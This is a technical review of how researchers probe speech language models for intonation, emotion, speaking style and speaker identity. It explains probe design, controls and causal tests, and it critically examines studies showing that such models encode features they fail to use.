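# Speech features that a speech language model encodes but does not use: probing and causal tests

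## What does speech carry beyond words, and how does a speech LLM take it in?

A speech language model, or speech LLM, is a language model that takes speech as input and answers in text or speech. Because it receives the sound itself and not just a transcript, it can in principle respond to how a person speaks as well as to what they say. To find out whether speech LLMs do this, researchers have since about 2025 examined the vectors that the models compute while producing an answer.

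The sentence "He is on the lilo" (an air mattress) can be a statement or a question, depending on its intonation. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, played recordings of such pairs to DeSTA2.5-Audio, a speech LLM with almost 9 billion parameters. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors separated the questions from the statements perfectly. They then asked the model whether each recording was a statement or a question, using three phrasings with the options in both orders. Its majority answer was always "statement" unless they described the intonation in writing. A model has a utilization gap when its answers reflect less about a feature than its internal vectors reveal.

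Nearly all the evidence on the gap between what speech models encode and what they use comes from models with published weights and roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot read or edit the internal vectors of a system such as Google's Gemini, because they can reach it only through an interface that returns answers.

### From sound to answer

Most speech LLMs have three parts: an encoder that turns sound into vectors, a projector that maps these vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model itself, here called the decoder, which produces the answer. Qwen2-Audio, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a typical example. It resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second and converts it into a mel-spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in 128 frequency bands for a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-Audio Technical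 Report*). The encoder turns the grid into a sequence of vectors, and a pooling step shortens the sequence until each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, so two seconds of speech become about 50 vectors.

Each of these vectors has 1,280 numbers, while the decoder works with vectors of 4,096. In Qwen2-Audio the projector that bridges the two is a single linear map, as Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, describe it:

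z = Wx + b

Here x is an encoder vector, z is the vector the decoder receives, and W is a 4,096 by 1,280 matrix of about 5 million weights. The map transforms each vector separately, so it cannot compare one moment with the next. A rise in pitch over half a second must either already be represented in the encoder's vectors or be computed by the decoder.

The decoder receives text and audio as a single sequence. *Model Card for Ultravox*, which documents another speech LLM, describes the usual arrangement, in which the written prompt contains a placeholder for the audio and the software replaces it with vectors derived from the recording. Each slot in the resulting sequence, called a position, holds either a piece of text (a token) or a slice of sound. A layer is one round of processing, in which the decoder updates the vector at every position using information from the positions before it.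 A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one position for one input. An output layer converts the last hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the first token of its answer.

Koduru and colleagues looked for tone of voice at 67 points in Qwen2-Audio: 33 in the encoder, one at the projector and 33 in the decoder. In the decoder they averaged the hidden states over the audio positions, whereas Peng and Nuchged used the hidden state at the last position, where the answer begins. The choice matters because a feature could be clearly present at the audio positions but never reach the last position.

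Some systems, such as Moshi and GLM-4-Voice, depart from this plan by representing speech as discrete units instead of continuous vectors (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *DeSTA2.5-Audio*). A fully encoder-free design would give the sound directly to the decoder. Other systems also generate speech. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) introduced a design in which a "Thinker" generates the text and a "Talker" produces the voice from the Thinker's internal vectors.

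### What the transcript leaves out

A speech-specific feature is a property of the sound that the transcript does not fix. Prosody, the pattern of pitch, timing and loudness in an utterance, is the main example, and emotion, speaking style and speaker identity are others. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the idea a precise form. Let A be the audio, T the transcript that a speech recognizer makes from it, and Y the label that somebody wants to predict. The acoustic surplus for that label is

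ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If questions and statements are equally common, a listener who has heard nothing has one bit of uncertainty about which it will be, the same as for a fair coin toss. The words "he is on the lilo" don't reduce that uncertainty, so I(T;Y) is zero. If the recording always shows which one it is, I(A;Y) is one bit, and so is the surplus. The surplus cannot be negative, because the recognizer computes T from A and cannot add information about Y that the audio lacked. For the same reason, it equals I(A;Y|T), the information about Y that the audio adds to the transcript.

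Topic classification has a surplus near zero. Billa used AG News, a set of news items with four topic labels, and had a speech synthesizer read them aloud, so the voice could add nothing about the topic that the text lacked. Transcript quality also hardly mattered. A text-only language model labeled 85.0 percent of the items correctly whether the transcripts came from a large recognizer or a much smaller one.

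Sarcasm, by contrast, often depends on delivery. "What a wonderful idea" can be sincere or scornful. Billa calls tasks of this kind text-insufficient and tasks like topic classification text-sufficient. The words can still help with text-insufficient tasks. The same text-only model reached 60.0 percent on a two-way sarcasm test, somewhat above chance, so a speech LLM that gets a sarcastic clip right may have done it from the words.

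The surplus also depends on what the transcript records. If a recognizer ends "He is on the lilo" with a question mark, the text now conveys the questioning intonation, and the surplus shrinks. The surplus describes the recordings and their labels, not any model. A large surplus means that the sound contains information a model could use, but it doesn't show whether the encoder keeps that information or the decoder responds to it.

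The text-only systems in these comparisons are cascades, in which speech recognition writes a transcript and a language model answers from the transcript alone. A plain cascade cannot use what speech carries beyond words, so it is a natural baseline. It is also hard to beat. On VoiceBench, a collection of spoken questions and commands, Lu and colleagues measured an overall score of 77.5 for a cascade and 74.5 for their own speech LLM, built on the same language model.

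Billa hypothesizes that on text-sufficient tasks, a speech LLM should give the same answers as a cascade with the same language model, including the same wrong answers. If the language models differed, a difference in answers could come from reasoning rather than sound. Billa therefore built matched cascades by pairing a recognizer with the language model inside each speech LLM. The match is doubtful for Qwen2-Audio, because Billa used Qwen2-7B, whereas Chu and colleagues name the older Qwen-7B as the model's foundation. Billa also attributes some of Qwen2-Audio's behavior to a cross-attention connection between encoder and decoder, which neither Chu and colleagues nor Koduru and colleagues describe. Both points weaken conclusions about why Qwen2-Audio differs from its cascade.

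### The models and the recordings

Seven models recur in this research.

- Whisper is a speech recognizer that OpenAI introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) and trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts that, as *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) points out, were not always accurate. It is not a speech LLM, but most of the others use a version of its encoder.
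- Ultravox, from the company Fixie.ai, connects a Whisper encoder to a frozen language model (one whose weights do not change in training), and its training rewards it for matching the outputs of the text-only original. The developers' project page, *Ultravox*, lists sensitivity to timing and emotion as something for the future.
- Qwen2-Audio has 8.2 billion parameters and answers in text only.
- Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has nearly the same encoder as Qwen2-Audio, but its developers also trained it to generate speech.
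- Audio Flamingo 3 is the work of Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Flamingo 3*, who retrained Whisper's encoder to support captions of speech, sounds and music, and attached it to the language model Qwen2.5-7B.
- DeSTA2.5-Audio keeps both Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B frozen and trains only the connection between them, on descriptions that spell out such things as emotion, pitch and volume.
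- Phi-4-Multimodal, which Microsoft presents in *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), is the exception among the encoders: it uses a conformer, a different type of network, and its projector maps 1,024 numbers to 3,072.

When DeSTA2.5-Audio detects speech, it can also run Whisper's recognizer and pass the transcript to the language model as text. If the transcript of a lilo recording ends in a question mark, the language model also receives the intonation as punctuation. This may partly explain why questions and statements separate so cleanly inside this model, and less cleanly in the three others that Peng and Nuchged tested.

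Newer systems are moving away from Whisper. The developers of Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model that *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tests on sarcasm, trained its encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. The encoder described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 40 million hours and produces only 6.25 vectors per second, so each vector covers 160 milliseconds, four times as much as in Qwen2-Audio. Peng and Nuchged left out Qwen3-Omni because it is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, and their methods assume a single path. Findings about the seven models above may not carry over to these newer systems.

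If the angry speakers in a corpus also use angry words, a classifier can detect the anger from the words alone, and a model can name it without using the voice. Four of the six main corpora avoid this by having speakers say the same words in different ways.

| Corpus | Recordings | Label | Same words across labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IViE | 430 clips, 72 readers, six UK dialects | question or statement | yes, in two of three sentence pairs; the third also changes a pronoun |
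| CREMA-D | 4,348 clips, 91 actors | four emotions | yes |
| VESUS | 10,073 clips, ten actors, over 250 short phrases | four emotions | yes |
| Expresso | four speakers | seven speaking styles, such as whispering and laughing | yes |
| MELD | 2,610 utterances from the series *Friends* | seven emotions | no |
| MUStARD | 690 clips from television shows | sarcastic or not | no |

The counts for the first three cover only the subsets that Peng and Nuchged selected. Expresso keeps the words the same across styles, even when they don't suit the delivery. Its speakers say both "Go to hell!" and a line from a weather forecast in all seven styles, including laughing. Speech controlled in this way is artificial. People reading prepared sentences on instruction may express an emotion more strongly than they would in conversation, so a feature that is easy to find in CREMA-D may be harder to find elsewhere.

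Some speech LLMs have also been trained on data from the corpora used to test them. Lu and colleagues list CREMA-D, MELD and Expresso among the training sources for DeSTA2.5-Audio, and Goel and colleagues used MELD to train Audio Flamingo 3. Good results on those corpora could reflect training on the same recordings. Peng and Nuchged discard the combination of DeSTA2.5-Audio and CREMA-D for this reason.

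### Present, decodable, controllable, used

Saying that a model "has" or "represents" tone of voice can mean at least four things, and the lilo recordings show why each meaning needs its own name.

A feature is present in the hidden states if they contain any information about it, however hard that information is to extract. This is a weak claim. For example, the raw sound wave contains all the information about the speaker's intonation, but a simple classifier would struggle to extract it from the air-pressure values. A feature is decodable if a stated kind of classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the hidden states better than stated controls, on recordings not used to train the probe. Decodable features are present, but a given probe may fail to detect a feature that is present, so a failed probe does not show that the model has lost the information.

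Neither claim concerns the model's behavior. A feature is controllable if editing its representation changes the output. Peng and Nuchged took a vector that points from the average statement toward the average question and added it to a late hidden state of DeSTA2.5-Audio, which raised the odds of the answer "question". The decoder can therefore respond to a change in that direction, but here the researchers supplied the change. In the unedited model, the difference between a spoken question and a spoken statement may be too small, or may compete with too much else, to affect the output. Peng and Nuchged caution that the experiment does not prove that the unedited model fully uses the state.

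A model uses a feature if the feature, as the unedited model represents it, affects a specified output. One test is to remove the feature and see whether the answer changes. Another is to compare the model's answers to recordings that differ only in that feature. Removal can show that a feature is what Billa calls "causally necessary", as distinct from "sufficient", which means that the information alone is enough to reproduce the model's answers.

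That definition covers only a model's stated output. DeSTA2.5-Audio gave the same one-word answer to both versions of the sentence, but intonation may still have changed the probability the model assigned to that word. Qwen2.5-Omni produces both text and speech, so a tone of voice that doesn't change its written answer might still affect how its spoken reply sounds. Koduru and colleagues examined only the text and list the spoken reply as an open question.

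## How does a probe work, and what does its accuracy show?

A researcher trains a probe to predict a speech feature from a model's hidden states while keeping the model's weights fixed. High accuracy on new recordings suggests that the feature can be decoded from those states, but it can also come from guessing a common label, memorization, or another property of the recordings that correlates with the feature.

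### Training a probe

Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, used a typical procedure on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio.

1. Choose where to read the model. Billa chose four points: the encoder's output, the projector's output, layer 16 of the decoder and the decoder's final layer.
2. Run every recording through the model with a neutral prompt, such as "Describe this audio", and save the vectors at those points.
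3. Average the vectors over all positions (pooling), so that each recording yields one vector h per point.
4. Standardize each coordinate of h by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates are on the same scale.
5. Fit a classifier on 80 percent of the recordings.
6. Measure its accuracy on the other 20 percent, and repeat with new random splits.

The classifier is usually logistic regression. It gives each label c a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

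p(c|h) = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h + b_k)

Training looks for the weights that minimize

½ Σ_c ‖w_c‖² − C Σ_i log p(y_i|h_i)

where y_i is the correct label of recording i. The second term grows when the probe gives correct labels a low probability. The first is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and a smaller C makes it count for more. Billa set C to 1. The penalty is needed because a probe has so many weights. For the six emotions in the full CREMA-D corpus, a probe on a 4,096-number hidden state has 24,576 of them and only about 6,000 training clips. Without a penalty it could fit the training labels even if they were random.

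Pitch and energy are quantities, so regression suits them. Ridge regression minimizes Σ_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + α‖w‖², where α sets the strength of the penalty. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, instead divided pitch, tempo and energy into "high", "normal" and "low" and trained classifiers to predict these levels. They acknowledge that using three levels may understate how much detail the models encode.

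Their probe also had a hidden layer of 500 units, which lets it detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. Researchers disagree about whether that is an advantage, and Belinkov (2021) reviews the debate in *Probing Classifiers*. There is a case for using the most powerful probe available to estimate how much information the hidden states hold. But a powerful probe may compute the feature itself instead of reading it from the hidden states, so many researchers prefer a linear one. The studies of speech LLMs mostly use linear probes, so their negative results show only that a feature is not linearly decodable.

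### What averaging over time discards

Averaging the vectors from a recording discards their order. If each vector recorded only the pitch at that moment, a reading of "He is on the lilo" that rises from low to high would have the same average as one that falls from high to low. Real hidden states also reflect neighboring moments, so some of them may encode that the pitch is rising, and the average would keep a trace of that. The trace can be faint, because a half-second rise at the end of a two-second recording affects about 12 of Qwen2-Audio's 50 vectors.

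Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) tested six audio encoders on 13 datasets in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*. They concluded that linear probes give a misleading measure of an encoder when each clip is pooled into one vector, because pooling discards events that occupy only part of the clip. A probe that gathered evidence separately for each class did notably better. A low score from a pooled probe may therefore result from the pooling.

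The choice of positions to average seems to matter less, at least in Ultravox. Billa's averages included the positions of the written prompt, which could have diluted the information from the audio. Averaging only the audio positions changed accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points. Billa's explanation is that by layer 16 the decoder has already spread audio information to other positions.

Pooling won't do for a transcript, where order is everything. In the cascade study, Billa tested how well hidden states encode text by training a linear classifier to assign a character, or a "blank", to each vector separately. The difficulty is that a transcript lists the characters without saying when each occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this by considering every possible timing. A rule B merges repeated characters and then deletes blanks, so that over four vectors "hhi_",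 "h_ii" and "_hhi" all become "hi". As *A Study of All-Convolutional Encoders for Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2017) sets out, the probability of a transcript z is the sum over all the sequences π that reduce to it:

p(z|x) = Σ_{π: B(π)=z} Π_t p(π_t|h_t)

Training raises this sum for the correct transcript. One gets a prediction by taking the most likely character at each vector and applying B. Billa scored the prediction as 1 minus the character error rate, which is the number of edits needed to correct the prediction divided by the length of the true transcript.

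This probe cannot combine neighbouring vectors, so a poor score may mean only that the text is spread across several of them. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) tests for this in handwriting recognition by adding a small recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions, then comparing error rates. If the network reduces the error rate only slightly, each vector already corresponds to the text by itself.

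### Chance, shuffled labels and random networks

The simplest control compares a probe's accuracy with guessing, but even this comparison can be made incorrectly. Billa's probe for speaker identity on CREMA-D, which read the final layer of Ultravox, had an accuracy of .137, which Billa describes as "at chance". With 91 speakers, random guessing has an accuracy of 1/91, or about .011, so the probe was right about 12 times as often. In a test set of about 1,490 clips, the probe would get about 204 right, while guessing would get about 16, with a standard deviation of 4. Always naming the most frequent speaker would match the probe only if that speaker had recorded about a seventh of the corpus.

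An accuracy of .137 is still low, about what one would get by guessing from a shortlist of seven speakers. But elsewhere in the same paper, Billa describes an accuracy of .556 over 40 speakers as 22 times chance, and by that measure .137 is also well above chance. The wording does not affect the paper's comparison with a model given additional training on emotion, whose speaker score is almost the same at .135. However, it could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that Ultravox's final layer no longer carries any information about the speaker.

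When labels are unbalanced, the right baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. Chiu and colleagues' emotion probes reached peak accuracies of 89 to 95.5 percent on eight possible emotions, where guessing at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time. But about 84 percent of their corpus comes from two collections in which every clip is labeled "Neutral". If the test set has the same mix, a probe that always predicted "Neutral" would be right at least 84 percent of the time.

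Another check is to shuffle the labels among the recordings and repeat the whole procedure. Accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has a leak, such as copies of the same clip in both the training and the test set. *The Null Token Knows* (2026) used this control on a probe that separates speech from non-speech in Whisper's decoder, and the score fell to 0.50, which is chance on its scale. Peng and Nuchged ran it on their probes and found about 0 bits of information. However, shuffling cannot reveal a confound, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything in the recordings, including whatever the probe was wrongly relying on.

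Probing a randomly initialized network can reveal a different error. Peng and Nuchged replaced each encoder's trained weights with random numbers and changed nothing else. On four-way emotion tasks, where chance is .25, probes on the random networks typically scored .38 to .60. Even a random network passes on some properties of its input, presumably including loudness, which helps distinguish anger from sadness. A probe could therefore reach .60 without using anything the encoder learned. Peng and Nuchged base their conclusions on the difference between the trained and random networks. They compare this difference only within a model, because they did not draw the random weights in the same way for all four models.

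### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorize. They trained probes on ELMo, a text model, to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag out of 45 and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

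| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer does nearly as well when the labels are random. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the linear probe was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognize, which helps the probe memorize their labels.

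Peng and Nuchged use shuffled labels as a control, citing Hewitt and Liang, and infer that their results reflect structure in the hidden states and not probe capacity. That inference is too strong, because even a probe that could memorize every training label would score at chance on new clips when labels are shuffled clip by clip. Hewitt and Liang instead give each word a fixed random tag, which a probe can memorize and apply when the word recurs in new text.

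Their method assumes that the hidden states contain nothing that helps with random tags, but hidden states usually encode which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tried the control on a probe that prompts the language model. Other tests in the paper had shown that this probe contributes little of its own, yet it got 74.48 percent of the random tags right. A high control score can therefore come from the representation as well as from the probe.

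Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences, and most speech features are of this kind. One solution is to design the random labels around the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For emotion in speech, the equivalent of the first control would be to give each speaker a random emotion label and test how well the probe learns these labels.

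### Confounds in recordings of speech

A probe trained to detect emotion may rely on who is speaking. If one character in a television series is angry in most scenes, the probe can learn that character's voice and predict anger from it. The remedy is to test on speakers who are absent from the training data. In leave-one-speaker-out testing, the researcher trains on all speakers but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every speaker. Peng and Nuchged did this for their encoder and projector probes, with 72 rounds for the readers in IViE and ten for the actors in VESUS. For CREMA-D, they reduced computing time by dividing the 91 actors into ten groups and leaving out one group at a time.

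Billa's random split puts the same actors in the training and test sets. CREMA-D's actors perform all the emotions, so recognizing the actor reveals little about the emotion. But the probe can still learn how each actor sounds when angry, so its accuracy may overstate how well it would do on new speakers. When the feature is speaker identity, a split by speaker is impossible, because a probe cannot identify a speaker who is missing from its training data.

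A speaker probe can rely on the recording channel instead of the voice. Billa's other speaker probes use LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings. If each reader used one microphone in one room, a probe could tell readers apart by background hum and echo alone. Checking for this requires recordings of the same speakers on different equipment, or at least in separate sessions, and not just different clips from the same sessions. Emotion probes can have the same problem. In Chiu and colleagues' corpus, the two large collections labeled "Neutral" are separate from the five emotional ones, so identifying a clip's collection would reveal a lot about its emotion.

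A probe can also predict the label from the words rather than the feature. The matched wording in CREMA-D, VESUS and IViE largely prevents this, but acoustic properties that vary with the label remain. For example, a probe for anger may be detecting loudness, and nothing described so far would reveal this.

### Bits and rankings

Accuracy ignores how confident a probe is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes confidence into account and states openly what kind of predictor it assumes. Let V be a family of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers, and let f[x](y) be the probability that a predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve:

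H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Predictive V-information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input, written ∅:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information, the quantity behind the acoustic surplus. If V is restricted, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. Decryption raises V-information, although no computation can raise mutual information. Speech recognition also raises V-information, since for a language model that reads only text, the transcript contains far more usable information about the topic than the sound wave. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that hidden states that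 encode a label in a highly nonlinear way can likewise contain high total information about it but low usable information.

Peng and Nuchged estimated V-information with linear classifiers because the model's own output layer is linear. The match is only partial, since the layers between the probed state and the output are nonlinear. The model may therefore be able to use information that a linear probe cannot. A trained probe can also pick up directions that the output layer does not use.

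They also report AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen question gets a higher "question" score than a randomly chosen statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For three of their four models, V-information was only .23 to .41 bits out of a possible 1, even though AUC was .81 to .83.

A ranking score such as AUC depends only on how the probe orders the clips. If a probe gives every question a 51 percent probability of being a question and every statement 49 percent, its AUC is a perfect 1, but it has reduced uncertainty by only 1 + log₂(0.51), or about 0.03 bits. A better-fitted probe would be more confident, so in principle this part of the disagreement would disappear. But with 430 clips and thousands of weights, a strong regularization penalty is hard to avoid, and it pushes the probabilities toward 50 percent.

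The two scales also differ when the fit is ideal. If the scores for questions and for statements follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of .82 corresponds to about 0.25 bits and an accuracy of 74 percent. The two curves still overlap a good deal at that AUC, so the two sets of numbers conflict less than they seem to. The estimates in bits are also uncertain. For Audio Flamingo 3, the estimate was .23 ± .28, a range that includes zero. Peng and Nuchged treat the evidence on intonation as weaker than that on emotion.

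### The logit lens

Peng and Nuchged's AUC scores come from the logit lens, a readout that needs no training. It applies the model's output layer, which normally receives only the final hidden state, to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last.

For questions and statements, Peng and Nuchged collected two sets of tokens. One contained "question", "asking", "query" and the question mark, and the other "statement", "stating", "fact" and the period. With z_t as the score of token t, the reading for a recording is

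s = log Σ_{t∈question} exp(z_t) − log Σ_{t∈statement} exp(z_t)

They computed s for every recording at every layer, used AUC to measure how well it ranked questions above statements, and labelled the layer with the highest AUC as L*. Picking the best of 28 or 32 layers tends to inflate the AUC slightly, unless the layer is chosen using separate recordings.

A probe is trained to find any direction in the hidden states that separates the labels, while the logit lens checks only the directions that the model's output layer already associates with particular words. A positive result from the lens is therefore closer to the model's behavior, because the hidden state already favors the right answer. A negative result is weaker evidence, since later layers may still convert the feature into a form that the output layer can read. In Phi-4-Multimodal on CREMA-D, the lens gave an AUC of only .61,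 but a linear probe extracted .93 of a possible 2 bits about the emotion.

The same difference appears with words. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) tested how often spoken words could be recovered from the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mixed speech and text. The logit lens ranked the correct word among its top ten candidates for about 62 percent of words, and a linear probe did so for over 80 percent.

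### Predicting hidden states from features

Probe accuracies for different features cannot be compared. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speaker could be decoded from wav2vec2, a speech encoder, with 94.5 percent accuracy and the phone (the individual speech sound) with 70.3 percent. The difference does not show that the encoder represents speakers more strongly than sounds, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in number of labels.

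Their alternative, the encoding probe, works in the opposite direction. It uses ridge regression to predict the hidden state from a list of known features: acoustic measurements, phones, speaker identity, syntax and word meaning. The score is the share of variation in the hidden states that the features fail to explain,

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

where SS_res is the sum of squared prediction errors and SS_tot the total squared variation around the mean. They then remove one group of features, fit the regression again, and record how much UV rises. The rise measures what that group contributes beyond all the others, on one scale for every group. It also deals with overlapping features. If speaker identity predicted nothing that the acoustic measurements didn't already predict, removing it would cost nothing. Shen and colleagues worked with single 20-to-25-millisecond frames, so they had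 no need to pool.

The two kinds of probe can disagree. After Shen and colleagues trained wav2vec2 to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode phones from its top layers, but phones contributed almost nothing to predicting those layers' hidden states. Phone information made up only a tiny part of the total variation in those states. A feature's share of the variation also doesn't show whether the model uses it, since a model's answer could depend on a small component and not on a large one. Shen and colleagues point out that their method only measures associations, that the ranking of features depends partly on how many numbers describe each one, and that ridge regression misses nonlinear relationships. They tested encoders and a text model, not speech LLMs.

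### Why decodable does not mean used

Researchers studying written language debated what a probe's accuracy shows before speech LLMs existed. Belinkov attributes the limits of probing to its design. The researcher trains the probe separately from the model, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's score. A high score shows that hidden states correlate with a property, but it does not show whether the property affects the model's predictions.

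Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on a task for which a property was useless. The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From about 390,000 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on equally many ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets of models for tense, using new sentences in which tense varied.

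The probes did almost equally well. For one recurrent network, accuracy was 82.8 percent after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent after training on ordinary ones, with a baseline of 50 percent. Results were similar when the probes tested whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. Memorizing words could not explain this accuracy, because the words that reveal the property did not appear in both the probe's training and test sentences.

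Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent in a network trained on the full collection. With random vectors, accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense varied in training. In a final experiment, the model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about it.

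These were small networks of an older type. The rule for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the original labels only 89 percent of the time, so the selection probably included some present-tense sentences. The letter experiment does not have that flaw. The finding about word vectors is relevant to speech LLMs because most of them start from a pretrained encoder. Emotion may be decodable from a decoder's hidden states because it was present in the encoder's output, even if the decoder never needed it.

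Decodability may still be a clue to whether a model uses a feature, but the evidence is mixed. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tended to make predictions consistent with properties that were easy to extract, and Tamkin and colleagues, who found that the features probes decoded best were not the ones that mattered most when the model was trained further. Testing whether a model uses a given feature requires intervening on its hidden states. Amnesic probing, for example, removes a property from them and measures how the model's predictions change.

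## Which speech features can be read from the hidden states, and at what depth?

Speaking style, emotion and loudness often remain decodable up to the last layer of a speech LLM's decoder, while pitch and speaker identity become harder to decode in deeper layers. How decodable a feature remains does not predict how well the model can name it. Koduru and colleagues compared three speech LLMs and found that the one with the most decodable speaking style in its last layer was the worst at describing that style.

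### Speaking style, layer by layer

They probed Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Chroma-4B (a spoken-dialogue model that can imitate a given voice) and, for comparison, Whisper's encoder. The recordings covered seven Expresso styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispering. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the style from the hidden states averaged over the audio positions. They tested the probe on each of the four speakers after training it on the other three. Random guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time.

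In all four encoders, accuracy started at about 50 percent in the first layer and peaked at 82 to 85 percent in the later ones. Whisper's encoder did about as well as the others, even though OpenAI trained it to transcribe speech rather than describe it. Possibly this is because whispering and laughter change how words sound, so a recognizer may need to detect them to compensate.

The three speech LLMs start to differ after the encoder. The first five rows give probe accuracy in percent, and the last row gives the share of clips whose tone the model described correctly.

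| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, best layer | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Projector | 78.5 | 81.3 | none |
| Entry to the decoder | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Middle of the decoder | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Last layer | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| Tone described correctly | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |

Style stays equally decodable throughout Qwen2-Audio's decoder and declines gradually in Qwen2.5-Omni's. In Chroma, accuracy drops to 57 percent, recovers to 80 percent and drops again. Koduru and colleagues suggest that Chroma partly reconstructs the style from context. But Expresso has the same sentences in every style, so the words cannot reveal the style, and no later computation can restore information missing from its input. Either the probe missed information that was present at the low point, or the information came in by another route. A probe with a hidden layer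 did no better at that point (55.7 percent), but both probes read an average over time, so both could miss information that depends on order.

They also measured how similarly each layer represents two styles, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X contain the hidden states of n sentences in one style, one row per sentence, and let Y contain the same sentences by the same speakers in another style. After subtracting the mean of each column,

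CKA(X,Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the sentences have the same arrangement relative to each other in both styles, and near 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

In Whisper, CKA stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 for every pair of styles, even in layers where the probe was right more than 80 percent of the time. Suppose that whispering added the same vector to every sentence's hidden state. CKA subtracts the means, which would remove that vector and make CKA exactly 1, but a linear probe could still use the vector to separate whispered sentences from normal ones. A high CKA therefore does not show that a model has lost the style, as Koduru and colleagues point out for Whisper. Yet for Chroma, they infer from a CKA near 1 that style collapses completely where the encoder meets the language model, so they did not probe the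 language model's 36 layers. In the next component they probed, the probe was still right 57 percent of the time, four times chance.

### From probe accuracy to descriptions of tone

Koduru and colleagues tested what the models could report by asking each one to state what the person was saying and briefly describe the tone, with seven examples such as "happy" and "whispering". They then used a list of keywords to sort the replies into categories.

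Qwen2-Audio described the tone correctly less than half as often as Qwen2.5-Omni. Lost information cannot explain this gap, because style is more decodable from Qwen2-Audio's last layer (78.7 percent, against 73.6 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni). The gap in correct descriptions was largest for whispering, which Qwen2.5-Omni identified in 94 percent of clips and Qwen2-Audio in 1 percent.

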